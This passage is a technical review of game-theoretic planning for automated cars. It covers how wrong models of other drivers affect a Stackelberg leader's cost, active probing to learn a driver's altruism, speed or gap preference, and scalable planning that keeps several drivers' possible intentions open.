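Salinas-Rodriguez and colleagues proved that the true model gives the leader the lowest cost from the update onwards if the players are in the same state at the update as they would have been under the true model. A wrong first guess usually breaks this condition. In the example, $x$ was 2.13 at the update instead of 1.22. There is no such guarantee before the update, because the true model minimises the cost of the whole game, not that of its first three steps.

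### Feedback play doesn't remove the problem

Even in a feedback equilibrium, which is time-consistent, a wrong model of the follower can give the leader a lower cost than the true model. In a second example, with eight steps and a new set of costs, the leader's cost is 347.2 with the true model and 299.4 with a wrong one.

Here each player's effort is proportional to the current error $x$. With the true model, the leader's effort is about 0.31 times $x$. With the wrong model, in which the follower cares much more about the error than the real follower does, the leader's effort is only about 0.01 times $x$. The real follower works harder to compensate, and its cost roughly doubles.

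The leader would do better here by committing to stay idle for the whole game. In a feedback equilibrium, a leader with the true model can't make that commitment, because helping is the better choice at each step. A leader with the wrong model stays idle by mistake. Salinas-Rodriguez and colleagues proved that some wrong beliefs give the leader a better outcome than the true one whenever a different sequence of rules would serve the leader better than the equilibrium does.

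However, the proof first finds the best sequence of rules against the real follower and then assumes a wrong belief that would produce it. An engineer would already have to know the real follower to choose that belief on purpose, so the proof doesn't give a practical method for a car.

### How often the wrong model wins

To see whether such cases are rare, Salinas-Rodriguez and colleagues simulated a leader that follows a reference path while avoiding another agent, the follower. The follower's true intention was to track the leader, ignore it or avoid it. Three versions of the leader each assumed one of these intentions throughout. A fourth updated its belief by Bayes' rule and acted on the most likely intention. Each experiment had 1,000 runs of 20 steps with random starting positions.

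When the follower was tracking or avoiding the leader, a wrong assumption sometimes gave the lowest cost, under both open-loop and feedback play. When the follower was indifferent, the true model always gave the lowest cost. Salinas-Rodriguez and colleagues caution that a longer list of possible intentions might change this last result, but that seems unlikely. The leader can't influence a follower who ignores it, so it faces an ordinary planning problem and gains nothing from a wrong forecast.

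The average result is more useful to an engineer. The experiments compared each assumption's cost with the lowest cost in the same run. On average, the true model stayed closest to that minimum, and wrong models cost much more. A wrong model sometimes gives a lower cost than the true one, but when it doesn't, the difference is larger.

These costs are a poor guide to safety. The simulation uses quadratic costs to keep the game solvable, and the leader's "avoidance" term penalises the two agents for being on the same side of a fixed point, however far apart they are. In a real merge, a collision carries a sharp penalty, so a leader that relies on help it doesn't get could lose far more than these simulations suggest.

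### Why watching may teach the car nothing

If the car is likely to plan best with the true model of the follower, it has to learn that model. He and colleagues note that earlier leader-follower planners learned only from a driver's past behaviour. A cautious car may never observe the behaviour it needs to learn the model.

Geary, Gouk and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Active Altruism Learning and Information Sufficiency for Autonomous Driving*, work this out for a lane change. The car is the leader in the game, but it doesn't know the altruism level $\alpha$ of the driver in the next lane, which is the weight that driver gives to the car's payoff. The car can nudge the driver by switching on its indicator or edging towards the line, to see how the driver responds.

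| | Driver gives way | Driver stays ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **Car merges ahead** | 3, −2 | −10, 3 |
| **Car merges behind** | 0, −2 | 1, 3 |
| **Car nudges** | 2, 0 | −1, 3 |

If the car merges ahead, the driver's payoff is $5\alpha - 2$ for giving way and $3 - 13\alpha$ for staying ahead, so the driver gives way when $\alpha$ is above 5/18. After a nudge, the driver gives way when $\alpha$ is above 1/2. If the car merges behind, every driver stays ahead.

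If all values of $\alpha$ are equally likely, the expected payoff is −0.61 for merging ahead, 0.5 for nudging and 1 for merging behind. The car therefore merges behind. Altruistic and selfish drivers respond alike to this, so the car's belief stays the same and it would merge behind in every later round, although 72% of drivers would have let it in.

### Paying the car to find out

Active methods add a bonus for actions that reveal information. The obvious bonus is information gain, the expected drop in the entropy (uncertainty) of the car's belief. Geary and colleagues object that this rewards the car for learning things it can't use. In another of their examples, a driver has already given way to the car's boldest move, so the car knows it can get its highest payoff of 5. The information bonus for a further test still rises from 0.45 to 0.60.

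Their alternative is the expected reward gain,

$$J = \lambda\,\big|F(b_{t+1}) - F(b_t)\big|,$$

where $b_t$ is the belief at step $t$, $F(b)$ is the sum of the expected payoffs of all the car's actions under that belief, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the car explores. In the same example this bonus falls from 1.25 to 0.41. Because it has the same units as the payoffs, $\lambda$ should also be easier to set.

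Geary and colleagues tested both bonuses in simulated lane changes. Against an altruistic driver ($\alpha = 0.9$), a car with no bonus merged behind. When the car with the information bonus nudged, the driver made room, but the car still merged behind because it never became confident enough to risk the −10. The car with the reward bonus nudged for longer and then merged ahead.

Against a selfish driver ($\alpha = 0.2$), the reward bonus led the car to try merging ahead even after the driver had refused a nudge, because only that move could show whether $\alpha$ lay between 5/18 and 1/2. The car later backed off and merged behind. By the payoffs in the table, a driver who has refused a nudge also refuses the merge 56% of the time, so the attempt has an expected payoff of −4.2, compared with 1 for merging behind. The car would need about six further rounds with the same driver to recover the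 difference, but a lane change happens only once.

Nudging once and then choosing the better merge is worth 2.5 on average over the two rounds, compared with 2 for merging behind in both. The case for probing therefore depends on the car having a mild test available and a limit that stops it from using a dangerous one.

Geary and colleagues also allow for a driver who thinks they are the leader. Such a driver would go first when $\alpha$ is below 1/2, so the car weights that outcome by its belief that $\alpha$ is below 1/2. The car then nudges before it commits and gives way if the driver refuses. But in the simulations, a planner that treats the driver as the follower always generated the driver's motion, so they did not test the car against a driver who also acts as leader.

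### Fifty seconds to learn a driver's speed

An automated car can also misjudge the driver behind it by blocking them, because a driver stuck at 20 m/s looks like someone who wants to drive at 20 m/s. In *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents*, Wang, Lyu and Dolan (2023) gave the car 30 candidate values for the driver's desired speed. The car updated the probability of each value with the noisily rational formula, alternating between 5 seconds of watching and 5 seconds of probing. While probing, it chose the actions it expected to change its belief the most.

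The simulated driver wanted to go at 25 m/s. After 50 seconds, the probing car's most likely value for this speed was 23.56 m/s, compared with 19.86 m/s for a car that only watched. The probing car then braked in front of the driver to push them into a faster lane, which raised the driver's speed by 20%. The driver followed the intelligent driver model, which differs from the planner's formula, so this is a fairer test than simulating the driver with the planner's own model.

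In a second test, the lane was about to end and the car had to learn how large a gap the driver wanted. After 70 seconds, the probing car estimated 48 metres and the watching car estimated 109. Wang and colleagues compare these figures with an average of 42 metres on US Highway 101. The formula that controlled their simulated driver gives 32 metres at that speed, so the probing car's estimate was still about 50% too high. But its better estimate let it open a smaller gap, which cut the total braking and accelerating of the background cars by 38%.

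At 20 m/s, a car covers a kilometre in 50 seconds, so this kind of probing suits a long stretch of motorway but not a ramp. Wang and colleagues also included safety in the planner only as a term whose weight they set by trial and error, and they simulated the vehicles as points without length.

### Tests that separate the suspects

A car could learn faster if it only had to recognise which of a few known types of driver it had met. Ward, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Active Inverse Learning in Stackelberg Trajectory Games*, have the leader choose its controls $u_L$ so that the types would respond as differently as possible:

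$$\max_{u_L} \; \min_{i < j} \; \sum_{t} \big\| \xi_t^{i} - \xi_t^{j} \big\|^2_{W_t^{ij}}.$$

Here $\xi_t^i$ is the follower's expected position and speed at time $t$ if it is type $i$, and $W_t^{ij}$ gives less weight to differences that the follower's randomness could hide. Because of the minimum, the leader tries to distinguish the two types that are hardest to tell apart.

In one game, a follower's small robot chased one of three robots that the leader controlled, and the leader sent the three in different directions to find out which one. In another, a driving assistant suggested a trajectory and had to work out whether the driver tends to go slower than suggested, at the suggested speed or faster. Over 100 simulations of each game, the leader's belief in the chase came orders of magnitude closer to the right type than when the leader moved at random. In the driving game, the advantage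 became significant only after six seconds, which is longer than many drivers have to settle a merge. The delay was partly because the edges of the road limited the trajectories the assistant could suggest.

During these tests the leader optimizes only for information and a smooth ride, and the method has no collision avoidance. It also doesn't account for deception. A driver who learns that a car backs off after a refused nudge has a reason to refuse every nudge. Even an honest driver may change during the test, because in He and colleagues' model a driver who thinks the car is a follower may decide to lead. A hesitant test could therefore make a driver more assertive, and the car could wrongly conclude that the driver was assertive from the start.

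In *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality*, Chen, Lei and colleagues (2025) also count the leader's own cost when choosing its action, so the leader explores only as far as the information justifies the added cost. They proved that the estimate converges to the follower's true costs as observations accumulate and that, with quadratic costs, play approaches the Stackelberg equilibrium. In simulation, play converged faster when the leader explored. These guarantees apply in the long run, but a car usually meets a driver only once.

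Two other designs avoid part of the problem. In Zhao and Zhu (2023), the leader learns a linear approximation of a follower robot's response without inferring the follower's objective. *Planning with Critical Decision Points*, by Ghose, Lewkowicz and colleagues, looks for places where a person's next action would be especially revealing and has the robot steer people towards them.

### Friend or foe

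A coarser approach models only whether the other person will help or hinder. Zhao, Hu and Sun proposed a Stackelberg "friend-or-foe" game in 2024 for cooperating with people of unknown intentions in confined spaces. Salinas-Rodriguez and colleagues cite it as an application of the setting they analyse, in which the leader revises its belief during the game.

In the merge game from the first section, a friend would be a lane driver who picks the reply that is best for the merging car, and a foe would be one who picks the worst. Merging is worth 3 with a friend and −10 with a foe, while waiting is worth 1 with a friend and 0 with a foe, so the car should merge if the probability of a friend is above 10/12, or about 83%. But this division leaves out the lane driver in that game, who wants to go first but would still yield to a car that has clearly committed itself. A car that treated this driver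 as a foe because of their reluctance to yield would wait when it could have merged.

### Keeping several intentions open

The car can also put off the decision. Suppose it gives the lane driver a 70% chance of yielding. Merging at once then has an expected payoff of −0.9, and waiting has a payoff of 1. If the car could find out what the driver intends before choosing, it would merge for a payoff of 3 in 70% of cases and wait for a payoff of 1 in the rest, which averages 2.4. A plan that suits both intentions for the first second or so is therefore worth using as long as the delay lowers the payoff by less than 1.4.

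Contingency games, including the context-triggered version, build such plans, but the computation grows quickly with the number of road users. *Fast and Scalable Game-Theoretic Trajectory Planning with Intentional Uncertainties* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reduces this computation by treating each possible intention of each road user as a separate player. A car that may go straight or turn left becomes two players, each with its own trajectory. Each player weighs its opponents' possible intentions by their probabilities.

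They then show that this is a potential game. Multiply each player's expected cost by the probability $p(t_i)$ of its intention $t_i$. The collision term that it shares with an intention $t_j$ of another road user now has the weight

$$p(t_i)\,p(t_j \mid t_i) = p(t_i, t_j),$$

which is the same for both players. With a symmetric collision penalty, the planner therefore only has to minimise the potential. A contingency game fits the same form, with the shared actions before the branching time as an added constraint.

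With a standard solver, solving time still grows with the cube of the number of players, so giving every road user two possible intentions instead of one makes solving about eight times slower. Huang and colleagues therefore split the problem into pieces that processors can solve in parallel. In their simulations and experiments, the method scaled better than the existing centralised and decentralised solvers they compared it with, and was fast enough for real-time planning.

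Nobody leads in this game, so the car can't gain from a threat that it later drops. But the method assumes that all road users hold the same probabilities about one another's intentions, and a human driver and a car's software have no way to agree on them. The probabilities also come from past motion and don't depend on what the car plans next. If the lane driver will show their intention only once the car starts to move over, a car that doesn't nudge toward the lane reaches the branching time knowing no more than before.
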